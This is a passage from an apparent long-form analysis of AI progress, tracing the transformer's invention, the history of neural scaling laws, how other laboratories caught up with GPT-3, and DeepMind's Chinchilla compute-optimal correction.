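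Google's loss of the lead in chatbots was therefore due at least as much to its caution as to the paper. The paper gave OpenAI the architecture, but Google also had it throughout the more than five years between the paper's publication and ChatGPT's release. The episode may discourage people who want a leading developer to use its lead for testing, because Google spent some of that time working on errors and offensive output, and a rival that knew its design released a chatbot first.

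### How long a comparable design would have taken

By 2017 many researchers were working on the same problem. As *Ilya's 30 Papers to Carmack* recounts, they spent about three years after 2014 fitting attention into every kind of network, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called attention the most interesting recent innovation in the field. Several groups had used self-attention, in which the words of a single passage attend to one another, for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarization. One design from 2016 used attention without any recurrence, but Uszkoreit was a co-author, so it doesn't show that people outside Google were close to the transformer.

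Other researchers had already found ways to process all the words at once. Vaswani and colleagues named three designs that did so with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. The Extended Neural GPU came from Google, ByteNet from Google's sister company DeepMind, and ConvS2S from Facebook in May 2017, a month before the transformer. Facebook researchers had also shown in December 2016 that a convolutional language model could compete with recurrent ones.

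ConvS2S is the best evidence that the wait would have been short. It trained in parallel and used attention between the source sentence and the translation. Its weakness was that distant words could influence each other only through a stack of layers, whereas self-attention connects any two words in one step. Facebook's team, or a reader of its paper, could have fixed this by replacing the convolutions with more attention. Google's team seems to have arrived at the transformer in a similar way. At a 2024 panel hosted by NVIDIA, Jones recalled that they had begun throwing away bits of the model to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better. Another group whose model combined attention with other components could have run the same test.

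There is also a case that others would have taken longer to develop the transformer. Researchers had combined attention with other networks for three years without relying on attention alone, and chance played a part in who took that step. Shazeer joined the project after hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. He then proposed scaling the attention formula, running several attention calculations in parallel and the method of marking positions. Jones thinks the setting mattered too. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he is trying to recreate the freedom that preceded the transformer, with little pressure to publish or compete. If such settings were rare in 2017, the idea could have come up in fewer places than the number of people interested in attention suggests.

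Later designs show that there were alternatives to the transformer. State-space models keep a running summary, as recurrent networks do, but update it by a rule simple enough for chips to process a whole passage in parallel during training. Mamba, a state-space model from December 2023, matched transformers twice its size at up to about 3 billion parameters. But it arrived six and a half years after the transformer, and its inventors had the transformer as a benchmark, so its success does not show that anyone could have built it in 2018. Shazeer told the NVIDIA panel that AI could have managed with recurrent networks, much as the industrial revolution could have run entirely on steam engines, but that it would have been a pain.

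A reasonable guess is that a group outside Google, most likely Facebook, would have published something about as good within six to eighteen months. The six-month estimate assumes that someone would soon have expanded ConvS2S's use of attention, while the eighteen-month estimate allows for the three years in which nobody had taken that step. If Google had tried to keep the design secret, it might have leaked sooner, because Polosukhin left in 2017 and Gomez was only an intern.

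The transformer's measured gain over LSTMs is a poor guide to how much the paper sped up later work, because by 2017 a rival could have used convolutions instead. In the French translation test, the big transformer did better than a single ConvS2S model, which is convolutional, and used 6.5 times less compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that gain equals about eight months of progress. On that figure, the paper brought later models forward by six to eight months at most, even if another design would have taken eighteen months to appear.

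This estimate could be too low, because translation models were tiny by later standards. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs fall further behind transformers as training grows. If convolutional networks do too, the transformer saved more than eight months by the time of GPT-3, and the paper's effect was limited only by how long a rival design would have taken to appear. The paper could then have brought some models forward by as much as eighteen months. GPT-3 probably gained less, since a rival design published by the end of 2018 would still have left OpenAI more than a year to use it.

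## Scaling laws before 2020 and how soon others would have found them

With the transformer, OpenAI had a network it could enlarge, but it still had to decide whether a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 would be worth the cost. It based that decision partly on its scaling laws, which it published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu and at several universities had already published parts of the same result, so rivals could have learned much of it without OpenAI.

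### The three power laws

Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss L follows a power law in each of three quantities, as long as nothing else is in short supply:

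L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N and D again count parameters and training tokens, though N excludes the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word positions. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the model size that makes the best use of that compute. The exponents show how fast the loss falls. The large constants depend on the method of splitting text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

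Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. Ten times the parameters cut it by 16 per cent, and ten times the data by 20 per cent. At one petaflop/s-day, the third formula gives a loss of 2.66, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of one in 14. At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the compute used to train GPT-3, the loss is 1.76 and the probability about one in six. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

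### From a gamble to a forecast

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so it is easy to extend. Suppose a developer trains four small models with 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 petaflop/s-days of compute. By the third formula, their losses will be 3.35, 2.98, 2.66 and 2.37, each 11 per cent below the one before. If the line continues, a run of 1,000 petaflop/s-days will reach 1.88. The four small runs together take about 1 per cent of the compute of the large one.

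Without such a line, the developer would have to pay for the large run to find out whether bigger models stop improving. Once the developer has the line, the main technical risk is that it bends within the next two powers of ten. Kaplan and colleagues had seen it hold over eight powers of ten. They also found that the loss falls along a predictable curve within a single run, so a developer can estimate the run's final loss early.

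The forecast was still uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits to measurements rather than theorems, because slopes differ between settings. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why their laws held, so they could not easily tell when to trust them. They also calculated that the laws had to fail beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Under their rule for efficient training, the amount of data grows slowly with compute, so beyond that point the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for that much text. GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of the estimated limit.

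Scaling laws also predicted a model's loss rather than what it could do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. A company that believed every formula in the paper still had to guess how much a model with a loss of 1.76 would be worth to its customers, whereas it could try GPT-3 for itself.

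### Earlier research on scaling

Researchers had been fitting curves like these for decades, mostly relating error to the amount of training data. In the early 1990s, theorists borrowed methods from statistical physics to predict how fast a learning system's error falls as it sees more examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) recounts that most of this theory gave a power law with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and her colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, proposed using such curves to predict which classifiers were worth training on a full database. They trained classifiers on small samples and fitted a curve to the errors.

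In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs on portions of a billion-word collection to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Hestness and colleagues interpreted the results as a power law too. But a 2017 study of image classifiers concluded that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, not as a power law.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu ran a much broader study than earlier ones, testing translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition with roughly 50 years of GPU time. In each field they trained versions of a leading model on portions of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each portion. The largest portion was roughly 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Error fell as a power law with dataset size in all four fields, with exponents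 of 0.066 for language models that predict words, 0.094 for those that predict characters, 0.128 for translation and about 0.3 for images and speech. Two quite different recurrent networks for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, so changing the design reduced error but didn't make it fall faster as data grew.

When the Baidu team's language models began to do worse than their curves predicted, the team took this as a sign of poor settings, and adjusting those settings closed much of the gap. The team also suggested that companies could use the curves to estimate how much compute a given accuracy would require, and plan their hardware accordingly. The idea of forecasting large training runs was therefore in print two years before OpenAI's paper.

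In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. Leaving out a correction for models too small to do better than guessing, it is:

L(N, D) = a·D^(−α) + b·N^(−β) + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and c is the error that neither more data nor a bigger model can remove. The researchers, most of them at MIT, Harvard and York University in Canada, tested the formula on six image datasets and three language datasets. On the largest dataset of each kind, they predicted the error of big models from models with a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on an eighth of the data. The predictions were off by less than 5 per cent on average. They also fixed in advance how the network would grow, which avoided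 the Baidu team's compute-intensive search for the best model at each size.

| Study | What it related to error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Data, and the best model size for each amount | Two to three powers of ten in data; speech models up to 193 million parameters |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Data and model size together | For language, a factor of 32 in data; models up to 41 million parameters |
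| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Data, model size, training time and compute | Eight powers of ten in compute; models up to 1.5 billion parameters |

### What OpenAI's paper added

Compute was the most important addition, because it is what a developer pays for. A company with the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues could estimate the loss for a given model and dataset, but it would still have had to work out how to divide a budget between them. Kaplan and colleagues supplied a rule for that. They also worked mainly with transformers, and their largest models were nearly 40 times the size of the largest language model in the 2019 study. OpenAI's paper therefore showed that the pattern seen in small recurrent networks also held in models like GPT-2.

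The paper also made it look easier to supply large models with enough text. In Baidu's experiments on predicting words, the best model size grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.69, so a model ten times larger would need about 28 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that 5.5 times as much was enough to prevent overfitting, which means learning the training text too closely to do well on anything else. A company that believed Baidu's figure might have expected to run out of good text, or of money to process it, long before its models got very large. OpenAI's figure implied that most of a growing budget should go toward making the model larger. DeepMind later found that models built this way were trained on too little data, but in 2020 the result was an argument for building something like GPT-3.

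### Baidu's claim to priority

The 2020 paper made scaling laws famous, and most people credit them to OpenAI. A later debate over whether Baidu discovered them first drew on the recollections of Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. He said in a November 2024 podcast that he had noticed a similar pattern at Baidu in late 2014. *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reports that he was working there on speech recognition with Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist.

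A publication from the time supports this account, which would be weak evidence by itself because it was given ten years later. Amodei was the first author of the paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recognition system. Hestness and colleagues found that, in the paper's results, the error rate of a 68-million-parameter model fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

Baidu has a better claim than OpenAI to the power law in data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues published a joint law for data and model size before OpenAI did. The compute law and the rule for allocating a compute budget came from OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI called the Baidu team's work perhaps the closest to theirs. They noted that the 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared after they had finished their own work, so the two groups found the joint law independently.

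Baidu and OpenAI are a weaker example of independent discovery, since Amodei guided the OpenAI project and may have brought the idea with him from Baidu. If he did, OpenAI learned about Baidu's work from him as well as from Baidu's paper, while other companies had only the paper.

### How soon others would have scaled up

The strongest reason to expect a short delay is that other companies were already building larger models. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. By that September NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. Microsoft's announcement came within weeks of the scaling-laws paper, too soon to have been a response. The largest model of this kind had grown about elevenfold in a year. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around the start of 2021,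 about eight months after OpenAI.

That extrapolation relies on only three models, and each step costs far more than the last. NVIDIA and Microsoft had their own reasons for building these models, which were good demonstrations of their software for training across many chips. The companies didn't need to believe that size was the main route to better AI, and without that belief they might not have paid for another tenfold increase. NVIDIA's model was also based closely on GPT-2, so OpenAI's publications contributed even to this trend.

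The Baidu paper suggests a longer delay. Nearly two and a half years passed between its publication and GPT-3, and no other company is known to have used it to justify a language model of comparable size. If a clear result can go unused for that long, a second paper with better formulas might have gone unused too.

But companies had good reasons not to act on the Baidu results in 2018. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues found implied that ten times the data would halve the error in speech recognition but cut the loss of a word-predicting model by only 14 per cent. The two measures are not directly comparable, but language did not look like the field that would gain most from scale. The Baidu team took the small exponent to mean that language models would need far more data to improve much, and asked how researchers might improve on the power law. Their language models were recurrent,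 their longest runs took six weeks, and their largest models often ran out of memory. Transformers and better training software had eased these problems by 2019. The lack of interest in 2018 is therefore only weak evidence of what companies would have done in 2020.

Measuring the laws would also have been much cheaper than building GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues did not need a model larger than GPT-2, and several companies could already train models of that size. Those companies lacked a reason to spend months on the measurements. Once one of them decided to spend tens of millions of dollars on a language model, checking the trend with a few small runs would have been an obvious precaution.

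### Where the six-month estimate comes from

Ben Cottier's estimate of six months (1 to 18) in the Rethink Priorities study is for another developer discovering either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities. He derived it from the model alone, by asking when people would have expected one trained with as much compute as GPT-3:

- Extending the average trends in training compute gave June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier gave this a weight of 30 per cent, because it describes typical models and GPT-3 was among the most expensive.
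- Large models often used about ten times the compute of the trend. Allowing for this gave July 2020, only two months after GPT-3, and he gave it a weight of 50 per cent.
- A researcher who had trained large language models guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This got the remaining 20 per cent.

The weighted average is 11 months. Cottier lowered it to six because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 was impressive but not surprising, and because leading developers had been taking more interest in pre-trained language models since 2018. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning. DeepMind had already begun enlarging its own language models, though one of its researchers told him that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push.

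The average depends heavily on the weights. Leaving out the July 2020 figure would raise it from 11 months to about 20, and using that figure alone would lower it to two months. Cottier got that figure by looking at a chart and judging how far above the trend a large model might normally be. Rethink Priorities warned that many of the study's conclusions relied on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence. The estimate is still useful because the extrapolation from NVIDIA's and Microsoft's models, which is a different method, gives a similar answer.

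It fits the scaling laws themselves less well. Compute trends are little help in predicting when someone would have plotted loss against compute, and a joint law for data and model size was already public by September 2019. Six months may be about right for the compute law if a company enlarging its models had decided to check the trend, but too short if none had seen a reason to.

OpenAI's staff already had the scaling results, so they did not need the January paper to build GPT-3. Cottier tentatively guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, three months before the paper came out. Publishing the laws could therefore have accelerated only other developers, who had them for four months before GPT-3 demonstrated more convincingly that scale worked. If OpenAI had withheld the paper but still published GPT-3, its rivals would have lacked the detailed formulas, but they would have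 waited only about four months longer to learn that scale worked.

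## How other developers caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 in May 2020 but never released the trained model, so rivals that wanted a similar model had to build their own. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities suggest that Google and DeepMind mainly lacked a reason to try, while most other developers lacked chips and experienced engineers. Published research could give developers a reason to try and some help with the engineering, but it couldn't provide the chips.

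### The models that followed

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer had trained it to predict the next token, with at least 10²³ operations (about a third of GPT-3's total) and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. The model also had to be dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3 and two that didn't meet his definition. In a wider survey up to September 2022, he found 13 models that did. He worked from public sources and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

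These are some of the models he covered. Several of the training dates are his own estimates.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 | |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
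| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar, later revised to worse |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar, later revised to worse |

DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, and Meta finished training OPT-175B about 27 months after. Rethink Priorities highlighted shorter intervals, giving seven months from GPT-3's publication to a better model, Gopher, and 23 months to a successful copy, OPT-175B. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first runs to the end of Gopher's training and the second to OPT-175B's publication. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until more than 18 months after GPT-3's paper.

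OPT-175B's success as a copy is also doubtful. Cottier required a replica to score within two percentage points of the original, and OPT-175B narrowly met that standard on average over 14 tests. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found Meta's much worse. One reader wondered if the comparison was unfair to Meta, because OpenAI had improved GPT-3 since 2020. Cottier thought the improvements probably mattered little, and conceded that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication. If it was not, even a wealthy company working from OpenAI's published settings had failed to reproduce GPT-3 after almost two years.

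### Belief at Google and DeepMind

According to the compute figures Cottier used, Google had trained its chatbot Meena with 1.1 × 10²³ operations by January 2020, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to match GPT-3, but that she did not know whether such a model would have been a priority.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that work on larger language models began there soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. He wanted the models for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Cottier concluded that OpenAI had paid the most attention to scaling, followed by DeepMind and then Google. He thought this explained why DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months and Google in about 18. But the idea of scaling may have reached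 DeepMind partly through Irving, before either the scaling-laws paper or GPT-3 came out.

Cottier inferred mostly by elimination that Google had not seen the value of such a model, since it seemed to lack nothing else. But Google might also have lacked a use for one. Turc said that Google was very skeptical of putting models that generate text into its own products, so it could have believed that a larger model would be better and still seen no reason to pay for it.

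The 18-month figure also makes Google look slower than it was. Google was enlarging its models well before PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. It had trained a 137-billion-parameter model by September 2021, though Cottier thought that model was probably worse than GPT-3.

### Chips and experience everywhere else

Most other developers could not have built GPT-3 even if they had been sure it would work. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million in compute, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $33 million. Experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. On a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost well under $1 million.

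Experience also matters, because a skilled team gets more out of the same chips. Cottier expressed the compute budget, B, as:

B = K · Q · c · D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and c is the standard rental price of one operation on a chip running at full speed. D is the fraction of that price the developer pays, which is lower for a company that owns its chips. U is the fraction of full speed that the team achieves. K is the total compute for the project, including experiments and failures, divided by the compute for the final run.

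For a model like GPT-3 at 2022 prices, Q times c is about $820,000. Cottier's example of a leading laboratory has K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, which gives a budget of about $1 million. His less experienced team rents its chips and has K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, so it needs about $8.6 million. If that team matched the leader's K and U while still renting, it would need about $2.1 million. In this example, know-how cuts the cost by a factor of four, and owning the chips halves what remains. The formula is a simplification, and Cottier was 70 per cent confident in the conclusions he drew from it.

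EleutherAI was founded to replicate GPT-3 but lacked the money. It began with free access to Google's chips, which were not enough. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, then lent it graphics processors for free as a way to test the hardware. EleutherAI used them to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Sid Black, who did most of the work, estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that his team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected that this was too high, because larger training runs bring problems that nobody on the team had yet faced.

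BLOOM's developers overcame the same obstacle with supercomputer time worth about €3 million from French research agencies. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly built a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

Even so, the cost fell quickly. OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's, and Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI. Meta used newer chips with 2.5 times the peak speed at a similar rental price. It also reported reaching 47 per cent of that peak, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-3, although developers may measure this differently. Together these two improvements cut the cost by a factor of about 5.6. Published engineering methods can account for at most the second improvement, a factor of 2.2, and some of that probably came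 from the newer chips' larger memory.

### What each disclosure was worth

Cottier also estimated the effect of particular disclosures, including some that OpenAI never made:

| Disclosure | Who would benefit | Estimated saving | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the training settings (published) | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8 per cent of total compute cost | 1 to 20 per cent |
| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
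| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it (withheld) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed and worked (published) | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

The 8 per cent saving is worth about $440,000. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier estimated that this saved two weeks in one part of his study and a month in another, which suggests how rough the figures are. The time saved would also have been shorter with full-time staff, because most of EleutherAI's contributors had other commitments.

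By these estimates, learning that GPT-3 worked helped Google and DeepMind more than the code would have helped anyone, though the ranges overlap. The leading laboratories already had their own training software. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that releasing code a year or more after a model would speed up these laboratories' next models by no more than a month.

Meta's schedule also suggests that method was not the main obstacle. Its project took an estimated 78 days from start to finished model, including 33 days of training. Saving two weeks would have been useful on an 11-week project, but two weeks is a small part of the 23 months between the two publications. For most of that time, Meta was not building a copy of GPT-3. It had the money to start sooner, so its case resembles Google's more than EleutherAI's.

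Withholding the code also protected OpenAI less than it might have hoped, because others published substitutes. In 2019, NVIDIA released Megatron-LM, software for training large language models. In April 2021, its researchers explained how to divide a very large model among thousands of chips, which OpenAI had not described for GPT-3. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to give it away, since it helps people train models on NVIDIA's chips. EleutherAI released a collection of training text, the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

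Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which datasets, tools and details from many developers accumulate until others can build a model that its owner never released. He judged that software tools had contributed most, followed by details scattered across papers, then smaller models and datasets. A single company can only partly limit a cascade because it controls only its own contributions.

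### The paper, the demonstration and the publicity

Most of the publicity that Cottier ranked as the largest accelerating factor did not come from the GPT-3 paper. Toby Shevlane, who studied the release for his thesis, found that OpenAI had written the paper in a way meant to avoid hype. OpenAI also skipped its usual blog post. For six weeks after the paper came out, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access to OpenAI's API, a service for sending text to the model and getting its reply, began posting demonstrations on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software.

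The ranking is tentative, because Cottier was very uncertain whether the hype had strongly influenced any particular leading developer. He could not tell whether Google and DeepMind had responded to inside knowledge, the paper, the demonstrations or some combination. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Gopher's training began in November 2020, late enough for DeepMind to have responded to the paper, the July demonstrations or both.

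GPT-3's influence is just as hard to separate from that of the scaling laws. Cottier thought the four months between the two papers were just enough for a developer with a model the size of GPT-2 to prepare, train and publish one the size of GPT-3, but nobody did. Large companies may need months merely to approve such a project, though, so we can infer little from this about what effect the scaling laws would have had by themselves.

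Developers credited GPT-3 more than the scaling laws with getting their projects started. DeepMind's team wrote that GPT-3 had inspired Gopher, and EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3. The scaling laws seem to have been more useful for planning. Stella Biderman, a leading contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, said that her team had used them to weigh its design choices.

The two papers also addressed different doubts. A researcher who had trained large language models told Cottier that before GPT-3, several groups were building bigger models every few months and getting better results, but not everyone realized that scale was the main reason. The scaling laws paper isolated the effect of size, but only for models up to about the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 showed that the trend continued to a model more than 100 times larger and demonstrated what such a model could do. This demonstration was probably more persuasive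 to executives deciding whether to spend millions of dollars, but the formulas gave them a reason to expect even better results from a model larger than GPT-3.

### Whether scaling had been a secret

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that training larger versions of existing kinds of model, with more data and compute, will keep making AI more capable, perhaps until it exceeds human intelligence. Few people acted on it before 2020. OpenAI withheld the GPT-3 model that year but published the paper describing it. According to Shevlane, some researchers worried about AI risk thought OpenAI should have withheld the paper instead, because it and OpenAI's other 2020 papers showed many onlookers how much could be gained from scale. In their view, the papers left less time to prepare for advanced AI by ending a period in which few people believed in scaling.

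*Just Pivot to AI*, an opinion post written after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, puts the change later. It argues that scaling remained a secret even though the proof was public, because most people in the field had not accepted it. According to the post, Meta was not convinced until ChatGPT that larger versions of existing systems could plausibly surpass human intelligence, and DeepMind had expected to need many fundamental advances. The post concludes that while the secret lasted, any impressive project carried an unacceptable risk of convincing more people that scaling worked, but that this objection became much weaker once the arms race had begun.

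However, DeepMind had trained Gopher almost two years before ChatGPT, and Meta had trained OPT-175B ten months before. By September 2022 there were at least a dozen GPT-3-like models. Their developers evidently believed in scaling enough to spend millions of dollars on it. Spending billions requires a stronger belief, which ChatGPT may well have spread. OPT-175B is poor evidence that Meta already held that stronger belief, since the company said it built the model to give researchers access. But the post cites no evidence for its claim about what Meta's leaders thought.

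The weaker belief spread after OpenAI's 2020 publications and was enough to get rivals to build models like GPT-3. Even if OpenAI had published neither paper, API users could have seen that a very large model worked, though they would not have learned how to train one.

### Holding the papers back

OpenAI and DeepMind both waited before publishing their GPT-3 and Gopher papers. Cottier guessed that testing GPT-3 and writing the paper took three months after training ended, so OpenAI could have published around January 2020, four months earlier than it did. By the same reasoning, DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months. Meta took four months to publish OPT-175B after training it, with no obvious reason to wait. If four months is the normal gap between training and publication, OpenAI's delay was closer to three months and DeepMind's was closer to eight.

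The motive for delaying publication was partly safety. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that delaying the GPT-3 paper was something the company could do about the risks of advanced AI, but added, "it's months, it doesn't really count". Waiting was also stressful, because another group might have published first. Irving said DeepMind had withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier supposed that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason.

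Cottier thought both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models, but did not estimate by how much. OpenAI's delay probably mattered more. If Google needed to see GPT-3 before it would commit to a similar model, publishing in January would have let it start up to four months earlier. By the time Gopher was ready, other companies already knew that very large models worked, so DeepMind's delay mostly kept them from learning about its methods and results.

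The study has a weakness in that it could count only models that their developers had made public. Cottier doubted that anyone else had been close to matching GPT-3 in May 2020, partly because nobody published a similar model in the following six months. But a developer could wait longer than that, as DeepMind did when it kept a better model unannounced for a year. Anthropic, founded by people who had worked on GPT-3, may also have kept a model private. One reader of the study guessed that it had matched GPT-3 by mid-2021. If so, its founders relied on their own experience of building GPT-3, and OpenAI could not have stopped them by withholding a paper.

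## Compute-optimal training: a published error and its correction

OpenAI's scaling laws included a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. The rule favoured size too heavily, and for two years OpenAI and its rivals trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used. Publishing the scaling laws may therefore have led readers to waste some compute, even as it encouraged them to scale up. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better rule, which let them all train better models with the same compute budget.

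### Dividing a compute budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs a compute budget of

C ≈ 6ND

A fixed compute budget sets the product of model size and the amount of training text, so a developer that doubles the model has to halve the text. A model that is too small lacks the capacity for much of what could be learned from the text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has learned what it could.

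Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put both exponents at about 0.5, so that size and text each grow 3.2-fold and the best ratio stays at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The difference between the two rules widens as compute increases. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be 155 times larger under OpenAI's rule and 32 times larger under DeepMind's.

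GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Using the approximation C = 6ND, where C is operations, N is parameters and D is tokens, its training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N², so the same compute would train a model with √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120), or about 51 billion, parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, OpenAI should have built a model less than a third of the size and trained it on more than three times as much text.

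### How DeepMind found the balance

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power for model size in three ways:

- They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a power of 0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. On a graph of loss against size, each budget produced a valley, with the best size at the bottom. This gave 0.49.
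- They fitted a formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments, which gave 0.46.

The formula has the same form as the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues had published in 2019:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The best model size for a compute budget C is the N that gives the lowest L when D = C/(6N). If α is the exponent on N and β the exponent on D, this N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so equal exponents give a power of exactly 0.5.

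This third estimate was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, using the position and colour of each dot, and could not reproduce the fit. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a large model, although DeepMind had used 20 for its own. DeepMind had also given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the power, which was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of its lead authors confirmed the cause: the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and so stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

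L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

It gives a power of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods.

Later checks support the main result. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) again recovered the data from a chart and estimated a power of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible curve-fitting methods describe the data better than the formula but recommend a similar split. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, two other research groups have confirmed that size and text should grow at roughly the same rate, though one found that better text favours larger models. The figure of 20 is therefore a rough guide, because the best ratio depends on the data.

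### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested its rule against its own largest model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the three methods, DeepMind estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute.

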